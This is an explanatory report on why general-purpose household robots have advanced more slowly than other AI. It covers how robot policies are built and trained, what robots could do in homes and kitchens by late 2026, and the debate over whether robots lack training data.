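# Why general-purpose household robots have advanced more slowly than other AI

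## What a general-purpose household robot is and how it is controlled

General-purpose household robots are machines meant to do many different chores in ordinary homes. They have advanced much more slowly than the rest of artificial intelligence (AI). At the end of 2026, AI systems prove open mathematical conjectures and write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, but no robot on sale can reliably cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen and clean up afterwards.

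Companies have started to sell robot services for some household tasks. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on a home-cleaning service with humanoids, which are robots shaped roughly like people. The headline of Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives a price of €26 an hour. Cooking is further off. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, found that as of February no general robot had attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or a salad, and none had cleaned a whole kitchen from start to finish.

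### What makes a robot general-purpose

A general-purpose household robot can do many different chores in homes that haven't been prepared for it, without being reprogrammed for each chore. Most familiar machines lack at least one of these abilities. A robot vacuum works in homes its maker never visited, but it does only one chore, and it drives around objects rather than handling them. A dishwasher washes plates inside a closed box, after a person has scraped and loaded them. Rivière and Denain describe a FANUC factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times; its program covers only that joint, in that factory. Cooking machines such as the Thermomix can make a dish, but they can't fetch the ingredients or wash the pan. Professional chefs use Zippy, a pair of robotic arms, to cook meat on a griddle, but people still have to do the peeling and cutting.

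A general-purpose household robot can have any body shape. A humanoid has the advantage of fitting into spaces built for people, but a pair of arms on a wheeled base would also qualify if it could do the work.

The definition does require manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects by touching them. Moving among objects is easier. Rivière and Denain point out that being 10 centimetres off course can be harmless when a robot is crossing a room, but not when it is reaching for a glass. They also note that a robot moving around has no contact forces to manage. These differences are a large part of why delivery robots and warehouse vehicles are in commercial use while most robots that handle household objects are still in laboratories.

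### Loading a dishwasher

Loading a dishwasher is enough to show the difficulty. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, an announcement from Figure, an American company that builds humanoids, shows that the job involves more than most people would guess.

The robot first has to find the plates, which may be half hidden under pans and cutlery. If they are stacked, it has to get a finger under the rim of the top plate and lift it without dragging the next one along. It has to grip a wet glass firmly enough to hold it but not so tightly that it breaks. The glass has to go into the rack upside down, so Figure's robot picks it up with one hand, turns it and places it with the other. The rack leaves about a centimetre of room for error. Sometimes a hand closes on air or a bowl catches on a prong. A useful robot has to detect the failure and try again, rather than continue through a fixed motion.

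Dishwasher loads also vary. Rivière and Denain observe that how full the dishwasher is and whether food has dried on the dishes both change the task, and that nobody had tested robots on these variations. They rated Figure's dishwasher demonstrations the most complete they found. The robot handled glasses, bowls and plates but no forks or knives, and Figure had not shown it working in a second kitchen.

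Figure's announcement also gives no success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. This is the natural measure of a household robot, but companies compute it in different ways. *π0.5* (2025), which describes a robot-control model from Physical Intelligence, another leading company, gives partial credit by averaging success over subtasks, for instance by counting the percentage of objects put in their proper place. This can make a robot seem much more reliable at the whole task than it is. A robot that places each of 30 dishes correctly 98% of the time would score 98%, but if its errors are independent and it never repairs one, it would place all 30 correctly only about 55% of the time.

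The other important measure is transfer, meaning success with homes, objects, tasks or robot bodies that were absent from the training data. Engineers call a result zero-shot when they collected no training data from the new case, but such a result is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what was new. For example, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026), Figure's Helix 2.5 completed whole chores in 56% of trials in 30 homes it had never entered, but Figure had already trained it on those chores elsewhere.

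### From camera image to movement

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. In current household robots, the policy is a neural network, usually a vision-language-action model. To build one, engineers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and adapt it to output movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, defines these models as requiring camera images and a language instruction as inputs, with input from other senses, such as touch, being optional.

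Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a more recent survey, write such a policy as

π(Aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ is the input at time t: the camera images, the instruction, and the robot's own state, such as the angles of its joints and the opening of its gripper. Aₜ is an action chunk, a short run of future movements that the network produces in one pass. The formula gives the probability of each possible chunk for a given input. The robot carries out a chunk, or the first part of one, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the chore is done.

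A large network runs only a few times a second, but a robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. RT-2, the 2023 model for which Google researchers coined the term "vision-language-action", ran one to three times a second at full size. One solution is to divide the work between a slow network and a fast one. Figure's Helix, announced in February 2025, is an early example.

When the robot is told to "put the plate in the rack", an onboard camera supplies an image, and sensors report the position of the wrists and fingers. The slow network, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), processes the image, the readings and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It outputs a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the information in the scene relevant to the task. The fast network has 80 million parameters. It combines the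 latest vector with newer images and readings, and 200 times a second it outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head, which have 35 degrees of freedom in all. Each vector is therefore used for about 22 to 29 commands. If the plate starts to slip, the fast network can correct the grip on its next pass without waiting for the slow one.

Two details made the arrangement practical. The fast network also estimates how much of the task is complete, and the system uses this estimate to determine when to start the next step. The vector is always slightly out of date by the time the fast network uses it, so Figure's engineers built the same delay into the training.

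Figure reported that robots running Helix picked up thousands of small household objects that were not in the training data. When told to "Pick up the desert item", one robot chose a toy cactus. Nobody had demonstrated that connection, so it must have come from the web data. Figure again reported no success rate. This first version of Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a third network that runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the whole robot balanced while it walks and carries things.

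Other designs use a single model instead of separate networks. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 first writes out the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces one second of joint movements, in 50 steps, to carry it out.

### How engineers train a policy

Training usually begins with demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the camera images and the movements. The operator repeats a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings, according to the designer of a set of test tasks for humanoids in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. For the first Helix, Figure collected about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour from several robots and operators. To pair the recordings with instructions, Figure showed each clip to a vision-language model and asked what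 command would have led to the action in the video.

The network then learns by imitation. The training procedure gives it a recorded image and instruction, compares its output with the movement the person actually made, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. It repeats this many times across the whole dataset. The procedure doesn't check whether the plate ended up in the rack. It makes the network's output more like the demonstrator's movements, and the robot succeeds at the task to the extent that the resemblance is close enough.

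Engineers usually train the network in two stages. In pretraining, they use broad data, which can include web images and text, recordings from many kinds of robot, and video of people. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a particular chore or robot, which can take far less data. Kadam and Parsa report about 10,000 hours of robot data behind π0, the predecessor of π0.5, while several systems adapt to a new task with around 50 demonstrations. Helix was unusual in using a single stage of robot training with no fine-tuning for each chore. Rivière and Denain found that the best results on harder household tasks still came from models fine-tuned on the specific task.

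Reinforcement learning scores the robot's own attempts at a task and makes the actions that led to better results more likely. One such method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, unaided attempts and corrections by human experts, and estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. Its developers applied it to folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, according to Kadam and Parsa, it more than doubled the amount of work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. People still had to step in during training.

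A robot can also practise in simulation, where its mistakes do no damage. Figure trained the balance network of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 environments in parallel, and varied the conditions at random so that the real world would resemble one more variation. Rivière and Denain judge that training in simulation works less well for handling objects than for moving around. Test scores from simulation also need careful interpretation. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some policies with near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks fail after small changes to the scene.

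### Why small errors grow

A robot's mistake changes what its cameras record next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. Suppose a robot grips a plate a little further to the left than any demonstrator did, and the plate tilts. The training data contain few images of tilted plates, so the network's output becomes less reliable, and the robot's next movement may tilt the plate further. A few steps later, the plate is jammed against the rack at an angle no demonstrator produced, so the training data contain no example of how to get it out.

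Researchers call this compounding error, and they worked out its worst case long before vision-language-action models existed. Suppose a chore takes T steps, and a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the demonstrator visited. If one mistake did not lead to others, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case as T²ε, because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can lead to mistakes at every remaining step. For a one-minute chore with ten decisions a second, T is 600. If ε is 1 in 10,000, Tε is 0.06 and T²ε is 36. The larger number is an upper bound, and most chores will stay well below it, but some problems reach it.

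Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the imperfect policy run, has the expert supply the correct action for every situation it gets into, adds these to the data and trains the policy again. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the expert could recover from the policy's errors within a few steps, which is possible with a tilted plate but not with a broken glass. The method also takes a lot of the expert's time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that repeated rounds with the expert are unnecessary if noise is added to the expert's movements during recording, because the data then contain small deviations along with their corrections.

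It is less clear how much compounding errors contribute to robots' failures in practice. Many robots carry out half a second or more of movement before using new images, and the common justification is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They found that compounding errors mattered, but less than a mismatch between human demonstrators, who act partly from memory, and most policies, which receive only the latest one or two images. Once policies received a long enough history, the best ones took in new images at every step. The study compared the two causes directly on only one simulated furniture-assembly task, so the result may not hold for kitchens. Still, it suggests that part of the weakness comes from how engineers have built these policies and could be fixed without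 more demonstrations.

### Three questions about the lag

How much can be fixed in this way bears on the question of why household robots lag behind other AI. Robots may have too little physical experience to learn from, or the main constraint may be the slow work of making bodies capable, reliable and safe around people. A third possibility is that physical skill requires a different kind of intelligence from mathematics or programming. The usual starting point for that view is Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are hard for computers while many tasks that people find hard are easy for them. This possibility needs separate consideration because, if it is right, better language models may do little for robots. Large companies can pay for more robots, teleoperators and computing power, but how much sooner that produces a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen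 depends on which of these explanations is right.

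## What robots can do in homes and kitchens at the end of 2026

Robots can now fold laundry and tidy a bedroom fairly reliably. They can do some kitchen cleaning tasks, but can cook a meal only when a person does some of the work. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies testing their own machines, and it is often unclear whether the robot in a video acted alone. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small count from a little-known website, looked at ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous, and five gave no indication either way.

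### Six household tasks

Rivière and Denain tried to get behind the videos in their February survey. They ran no trials themselves. For each task they took whichever robot did best, whatever its shape, and reviewed the evidence on its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new homes and objects. They left out robots that follow a script or have a remote operator. Then they gave the task one of five grades:

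- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the necessary skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or for a limited purpose.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

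None of the six household tasks got beyond the third grade.

| Task | Grade, February 2026 | What robots had done | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Made a peanut butter sandwich and an omelette; cooked shrimp; grilled meat | Sandwich 2.5 times slower than a person; grilling at about 60% of human speed |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Picked up a can, went to a plant and poured, with spills | Within a factor of two of a person |
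| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped surfaces or put things away; no robot did all three | Dishwasher work about 40% slower than a person |
| Taking out rubbish | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, or dropped one into an outdoor bin | About ten times slower |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Towels about five times slower, jeans at least ten |
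| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put clothes and toys away and made beds, including in unfamiliar homes | Slow; companies often speed up the videos, by up to ten times |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a much lower success rate of about 12% for household tasks. Both results can be right, because a company that reports 95% on T-shirts has usually trained its robot on folding, while an average over many chores includes plenty that nobody has prepared a robot for.

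The 95% and 75% figures for laundry come from Physical Intelligence's own trials. The company also showed its π0.6 model folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, which is the best evidence that robots can do this task in unfamiliar settings. But a T-shirt that started inside out took the robot about twenty times as long as it would take a person, and the robot could fold a shirt only if somebody had already buttoned it.

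DYNA Robotics, a Californian company, has kept its robots working for much longer. Rivière and Denain describe a 24-hour run in which its DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%, or about five failures. They put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. This is hard to reconcile with the count, because 850 napkins in 24 hours is about one every 100 seconds, and most people can fold a napkin in much less than a minute. Perhaps the comparison covers only the folding itself, or the person was working carefully.

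DYNA then used its system at a commercial laundry, where it folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months. About 99% passed the quality check. At roughly 2,200 towels a day, about 22 would have failed, and laundry staff can easily refold that many. Towels and napkins are also flat and nearly identical, unlike a family's laundry. DYNA's improved model can fold shirts of various fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour, but the commercial work in the survey involved only towels and napkins.

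In October 2026 DYNA previewed Taku, a robot with a partly human shape. According to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), the company says that Taku can load washing machines, fold towels, chop vegetables and stock shelves without help, and that hotels, restaurants and laundromats already use its technology. Towel folding therefore deserves a higher grade than "validated in lab", but household laundry as a whole doesn't yet, because no company has shown a robot handling the full range of ordinary clothes for paying customers.

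π0.5 has the strongest results for tidying bedrooms. Physical Intelligence trained it on data from about 104 homes, and it performed nearly as well in unfamiliar homes as a version trained on data from those homes. It often failed on the first try, but this does little harm in a bedroom, because the robot can pick up a sock that misses the laundry basket and try again.

More has changed in kitchens since February. Rivière and Denain defined cleaning a kitchen as three jobs: loading and starting the dishwasher, cleaning and storing the other items, and clearing debris from the surfaces. They found that Figure had shown robots working with dishwashers, and that Physical Intelligence had shown robots scrubbing a greasy pan and wiping counters. Sunday, an American start-up, had shown its robot, still at the alpha stage, handling cutlery, which was missing from Figure's demonstrations.

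Since the survey, Figure has tested transfer to new homes with Helix 2.5, and Chinese companies have begun to combine kitchen jobs. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes the SeeLight S1, a wheeled robot from the company GigaAI, clearing a table and loading a dishwasher in a model apartment in Wuhan. The company can prepare a model apartment in advance, and the report gives no success rate. The best figure for whole chores in unfamiliar homes is Helix 2.5's 56%, so "significant limits" still seems about right, although "in lab" no longer does.

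Later evidence on watering plants is more limited. The robot in the survey, a Unitree G1 running software from the Chinese company MindOn, poured water on the leaves and the floor. In August 2026, a robot from the Shenzhen company X Square Robot watered plants, collected a takeaway and cleared a table at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, according to the Xinhua news report *世界机器人大会现场，TA们“上得厅堂下得厨房”* (戴 and 张, 2026). This was a trade-show demonstration with no count of spills or of unfamiliar plants, so it isn't enough to raise the grade.

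As of February, no robot had removed a rubbish bag from an indoor bin or tied one shut. Tesla's Optimus picked up a bag that was already out of its bin, in a training warehouse. A robot from Loki Robotics carried a bag through a building and into a lift, but it could not have closed the bag because it had only one hand. By then, Loki's robots had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for six months, with remote operators taking over in many unusual cases.

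### Cooking

Rivière and Denain's demanding standard for cooking requires a robot to make a simple sandwich such as a BLT, a pasta dish and a salad, including the peeling and chopping. The robot can use ordinary appliances, and it doesn't have to be as reliable as a person, as long as the pasta isn't badly overcooked. It must then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, such as carbonara if it can already make spaghetti bolognese. Nobody had tried this last part, which is one reason cooking got a lower grade than watering plants.

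The survey's finding that no general robot had attempted a complete recipe now needs qualifying. On 16 November 2026 Alexander Koch, the founder of Tau Robotics in San Francisco, posted a video of one of the company's humanoids making him a burger. Edwards (2026) reports in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* that the robot unpacked the bags, prepared the ingredients, cooked them, assembled the burger, then tidied up. The video is uncut and runs at four times normal speed.

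The video shows that the robot's arms and hands can complete every step of making a burger when a person supplies some of the judgement. A remote operator guided its control system "at different levels", so the video isn't evidence of autonomous cooking, and the robot would not have qualified for the survey. A year earlier, Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, had yet to see a humanoid finish any household chore from start to end. The video meets that standard only if help from an operator is allowed. Koch chose which video to post, and the number of earlier failed attempts is unknown.

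The autonomous demonstrations are simpler. GigaAI's robot served breakfast in under eight minutes by fetching bread and heating chicken that somebody had already fried. At the Beijing conference, a Galbot robot put bread in a toaster, poured a drink while it waited and moved the toast to a plate. Staff interfered by moving the bread and the cup and taking away the jug. According to 戴 and 张, the robot stopped, found the objects again and carried on.

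This test is more informative than most because a robot replaying fixed movements would have failed it. But the staff chose the disturbances, and in both breakfasts the appliance controlled the heat. A toaster switches itself off, but a robot using a frying pan has to judge when the food is done.

Cooking is harder than the other chores largely because food keeps changing while the robot works. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up and try again, but a burger keeps browning while the robot fumbles with the spatula, so each further attempt makes the result worse. Retrying, which helps π0.5 clean a messy bedroom, is therefore much less useful at a stove.

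Slowness matters more in cooking for the same reason. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry is still worth having, since its owner can do something else in the meantime. But a robot that takes four times as long as a person to drain pasta will overcook it, unless its policy allows for the delay and starts early. They consider robots already fast enough to cook, but their example of a robot making a sandwich 2.5 times slower than a person is weak support, because a sandwich doesn't overcook. The grilling robot Zippy, which works at about 60% of human speed, is better evidence, though it does only the griddle work.

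Mistakes can also be dangerous in a kitchen, where there are knives, hot oil and flames. Layouts and appliances differ from one home to the next. A robot that folds one shirt in twenty badly is a nuisance, but few people would leave a robot alone with a gas hob if it made serious mistakes that often.

Restaurants avoid many of these problems by giving a machine only part of the work. Zippy's customers include a chef with two Michelin stars. Its robot arms adjust to the ingredient in the pan and can use professional equipment such as a flat-top griddle or a tilting skillet. The equipment stays in the same place every day, and a cook is nearby if something burns. The machine can therefore be useful even if it can't find the onions, open an unfamiliar packet or wash the skillet.

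More machines of this kind are on the way. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Companies Are Unleashing AI-Powered Robo-Chefs*, reports that several Chinese companies showed cooking robots at the Beijing conference. DYNA's claim that Taku can chop vegetables may matter more, because restaurant staff still do the preparation by hand. But a robot that chops carrots all day in a hotel kitchen may see only a few kinds of knife and board, so success there wouldn't show that it could make dinner in an unfamiliar home. "Early research stage" is still a fair description of robot cooking in homes.

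### Places where robots already work

Robots handle objects reliably in some warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items from storage pods and puts them into compartments at close to human speed. It adjusts its grip to the item, so it can pick up a book or a bag of sweets, and it alerts a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

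Both robots avoid much of what makes a home difficult. Vulcan can barely move from its position, and people stay out of its work zone. An employee has to bring Stretch to the right container. The objects vary a great deal, but the surroundings and the job hardly do, and Amazon can rearrange its shelves to suit Vulcan. A household robot would be much less appealing if its owner had to rearrange the cupboards for it or retrain it after buying new pans.

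General robot models are now reaching factories too. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, in what the company called a proof of concept. At one part a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean two or three failures an hour, which is tolerable in a trial with engineers present but probably too many for routine production. A production line is also much easier for a robot than a kitchen, because the same parts keep arriving in the same area.

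Delivery robots work in less orderly places, including public streets. Uber Eats has used wheeled robots in parts of Japan for about two years, and drones carry meals to customers in a few American cities. They succeed mainly because they have a lot of room for error. A robot 60 centimetres wide travelling down the middle of a two-metre pavement can drift 70 centimetres to either side before it leaves the pavement, and its cameras will show the drift long before then. Correcting the drift is easy because the pavement hasn't changed in the meantime.

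A robot's hand has perhaps a centimetre to spare as it closes on a glass, and touching the glass can move it. How the glass then moves depends on its weight, how slippery it is and how hard the fingers press, none of which a camera measures well. The robot may not detect a poor grip until the glass starts to slide, which leaves only a fraction of a second to respond.

A delivery robot that can't continue can usually stop and wait for help. This isn't always harmless, as wheeled robots sometimes get stuck in the middle of a road, but it doesn't spoil the meal. A robot that stops while tipping a full pan, however, may spill it.

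### What a household can buy

Most robots that people buy for their homes are still built for narrow tasks. Rivière and Denain put the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion. They estimate that a general-purpose robot could find a large market at around $20,000 if it folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability. A professional cleaner in the United States averages about $175 a visit, so a household that replaced a weekly visit would save $20,000 in a little over two years.

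NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. It is 168 centimetres tall and runs for four hours on a charge. It weighs 30 kilograms, about half as much as its competitors, to make it safer around children and pets. It should be able to open doors, fetch objects and switch on lights from the start, but needs further training for laundry, cleaning and kitchen work.

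So far, buyers have mainly been able to reserve 1X's NEO robot. The company began taking orders in October 2025, and the first year's production sold out within five days, according to Oitzman in The Robot Report. In April 2026, 1X presented its factory in Hayward, California, in *NEO Factory*. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that robots from the factory were going to 1X's own testing programmes before any went to customers.

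*Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming" on 3 November, though 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had promised that it would reach homes before the end of the year. 1X doesn't appear to have announced how many customers, if any, have received one. Its employees have found a use for defective NEO heads. When somebody asked one of the heads to choose a film, it found *The Lord of the Rings* and played it on the television. NEO's speech and general knowledge, which other AI systems share, already work well enough to be useful without a body.

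For chores that NEO can't do alone, 1X offers Expert Mode. The owner picks a task and a time in an app, and a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot through its cameras. 1X then uses the recording as training data. Børnich has acknowledged that operators will do a considerable part of the work at first, but gave no percentage. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, 1X had not specified which functions would be autonomous at launch.

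Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO. It put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and brought water from the refrigerator, all under an operator's control. When the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork tried the robot, it lost its balance and failed to pick an object up from the floor, according to Компьютерра. Both sessions are better evidence about NEO's body than about its control policy. An operator could do several ordinary chores with NEO's hands, so its limitation was autonomy, at least for these chores.

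The tests are also getting old, because the robot that reviewers tried in 2025 was a predecessor of the one due in 2026, according to the technology website Notebookcheck. 1X has since given NEO new hands with touch sensors, water protection and better force control, but Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that the hands still depend on reliable autonomy. No independent hands-on test of the production model seems to have appeared by early December.

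People who only want the cleaning done can already hire a humanoid robot by the hour. Edwards reports that Tau launched its service in San Francisco in July 2026 at $30 an hour and has since expanded to Los Angeles and New York. If its cleaning robots work like the one that made the burger, customers are partly paying for remote human labour. The service may still be good, but bookings would not then measure what the robots do unaided.

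Other companies are further from selling to households. Elon Musk now expects Tesla to deliver Optimus to outside customers around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He said the robot's AI, mechanical design and durability were still unsolved, including how to keep it from wearing out after a month. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, expects its Iron humanoid to reach homes in one to two years (Poultney, 2026, *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*). GigaAI is ahead of both, having placed a first batch of 100 SeeLight S1 robots in household tests. If the company publishes the results, they should be more informative than the model apartment.

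Humanoid bodies are already on sale. Rivière and Denain list the Unitree G1 at $13,500 and Figure's latest robot at $130,000, but the G1 that watered plants needed another company's software to do it. Sales are also growing. The industry website HumanoidMegaHub, citing the market-research firm Counterpoint, reports that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, led by the Chinese maker AgiBot. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where a robot can be worth its price even if it can't do housework.

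## The view that robots lack data

Many people who train robots think that the learning methods already work and that robots have too little data to learn from. Developers of language models got most of their training text almost free, because people had spent decades putting it online for other reasons. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and puts the total stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion. No comparable stock of physical experience exists, because hardly anyone had a reason to record their hand movements while washing up. Figure's *Project Go-Big*, which announced a plan to film people in their homes, says that there is no "YouTube for robot behaviors".

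Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, calls robotics "science rich and data poor". This view has a good precedent in language and image models, which improved greatly once researchers trained similar networks on much more data. Some roboticists see the same thing starting in their own field. Russ Tedrake of MIT trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, as the demonstrations grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. If this continues, the tilted plate that jams in the dishwasher rack reflects a gap in the data that a large enough collection will fill.

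### The 100,000-year figure

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known estimate of the shortage in an August 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), which ran alongside a debate among leading researchers. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of teleoperated robot data came to about one year.

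Goldberg's editorial doesn't list the inputs to this estimate. It refers to a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the conversion. Ordinary assumptions give a similar answer, though. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, a data scientist's notes that cover a related calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, supplies a full set:

- 10 trillion tokens, at 0.75 words per token, make 7.5 trillion words.
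- At 250 words a minute, reading them takes 30 billion minutes, or 500 million hours.
- At eight hours a day, this is about 170,000 years. Without any breaks, it is about 57,000.

The 100,000-year figure lies between the two. Text that takes 100,000 years to read non-stop would contain about 17.5 trillion tokens, which is reasonable, since Potter puts the training data of the largest current models at tens of trillions.

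The arithmetic therefore gives a reasonable rough estimate of the amount of text, but it is much less clear that robots need to match it. GPT-3 was already useful for some kinds of writing after training on 300 billion tokens, which would take only about 1,700 years to read without breaks. A household robot also doesn't need a physical equivalent of everything on the web, such as pages about tax law or the history of Portugal. Goldberg, by contrast, said in The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that training robots is more complex than training language models and will take much more data.

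A bigger problem is that an hour of reading isn't comparable to an hour of robot work. An hour of reading covers 15,000 words. A robot that receives 50 commands a second gets 180,000 in an hour, each with a target for every joint, and its cameras record video throughout. The robot's hour contains far more data, but much of it is repetitive, such as a hand crossing the same stretch of table to reach each of 400 towels. By contrast, Vedder points out that almost every new web page added something to a language model's training, even if it was only a new kind of typing error.

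Many hours of robot data can be of little use for household tasks. Machines made by Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, have sorted more than 100 million packages, and he reports that they gathered 22 years of data in four years, or about seven seconds per package. This is 22 times as much as the largest teleoperated set he cites, but it would teach a robot very little about hanging up a shirt. Nobody knows how many hours of robot work are equivalent to an hour of reading, but the 100,000-year figure is in effect based on a ratio of one to one.

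### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun, who thinks that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, compares bytes instead of hours. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes the steps. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second. This gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 1,000,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bytes,

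which LeCun rounds to 10¹⁴. A large language model's training text also comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and LeCun estimates that it would take 400,000 years to read. So a small child has received about as much raw data through the eyes as the model received in text.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the earlier version that Le wrote down, the child had taken in 50 times as much data as the largest models, mainly because LeCun had assumed that the two eyes together received 20 megabytes a second. Bytes are also a poor measure of learning. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 60 megabytes. LeCun considers this redundancy useful, since a network can learn by predicting one part of a scene from another, but a byte from the wall is still less useful than a byte of text. The calculation also covers only vision. Children move, feel what happens and try again, with a brain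 that evolution has shaped for learning this way. Even with these advantages, a four-year-old who can pick up a glass still can't cook dinner.

LeCun's numbers count against the view that robots lack only data. Sixteen thousand hours is less than two years of continuous video, and several robot companies now have far more. Either children learn from experience much more efficiently than current networks, or their experience contains something that the companies' recordings don't.

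Supporters of the data view can reasonably reply that language models were inefficient too. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. GPT-3 trained on almost 4,000 times as many, which was possible because the text was available. If robots also need almost 4,000 times as much experience as a child, they need about 60 million hours, or roughly 7,000 years. This crude estimate is much smaller than Goldberg's, but no robot company has close to that much experience to train on.

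### Where physical data can come from

Each way of recording physical work leaves out something that a robot needs.

| Source | Cost | Realism | What it fails to record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | High, since every hour takes a robot and an operator | Real objects and the robot's own body | The speed and fluency of a person's own hands |
| Video of people | Low to film, higher to prepare | Real homes and skilled work, but human hands | Forces, touch and the commands a robot would need |
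| Gloves and handheld grippers | Fairly low, since no robot is present | Real objects, with movements closer to a robot's | The limits of the robot's arms and balance |
| Simulation | Very low per hour | Good for walking, poor for handling objects | True friction and small changes of shape |
| Robots at work | Customers pay for part or all of it | Fully real | Jobs the robot can't yet do |

Teleoperation has the great advantage of recording movements the robot can make. But operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they work clumsily, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Goldberg told The Robot Report that eight hours of work yields just eight hours of data.

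The equipment has become cheaper. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, gives a price of a little over $30,000 for a mobile kit with four arms, about what a single research arm used to cost. Labour is still expensive, and so is collecting data in varied settings. For a dataset called DROID, 50 people on three continents recorded robots in realistic settings, including students' homes. In *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, Davison reports that Karl Pertsch, a researcher who helped organise the wider project, recalled a colleague spending a lot of time driving robots around in rented vans. The data company Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour for training data, according to the news article *How to train your robot, over and over*.

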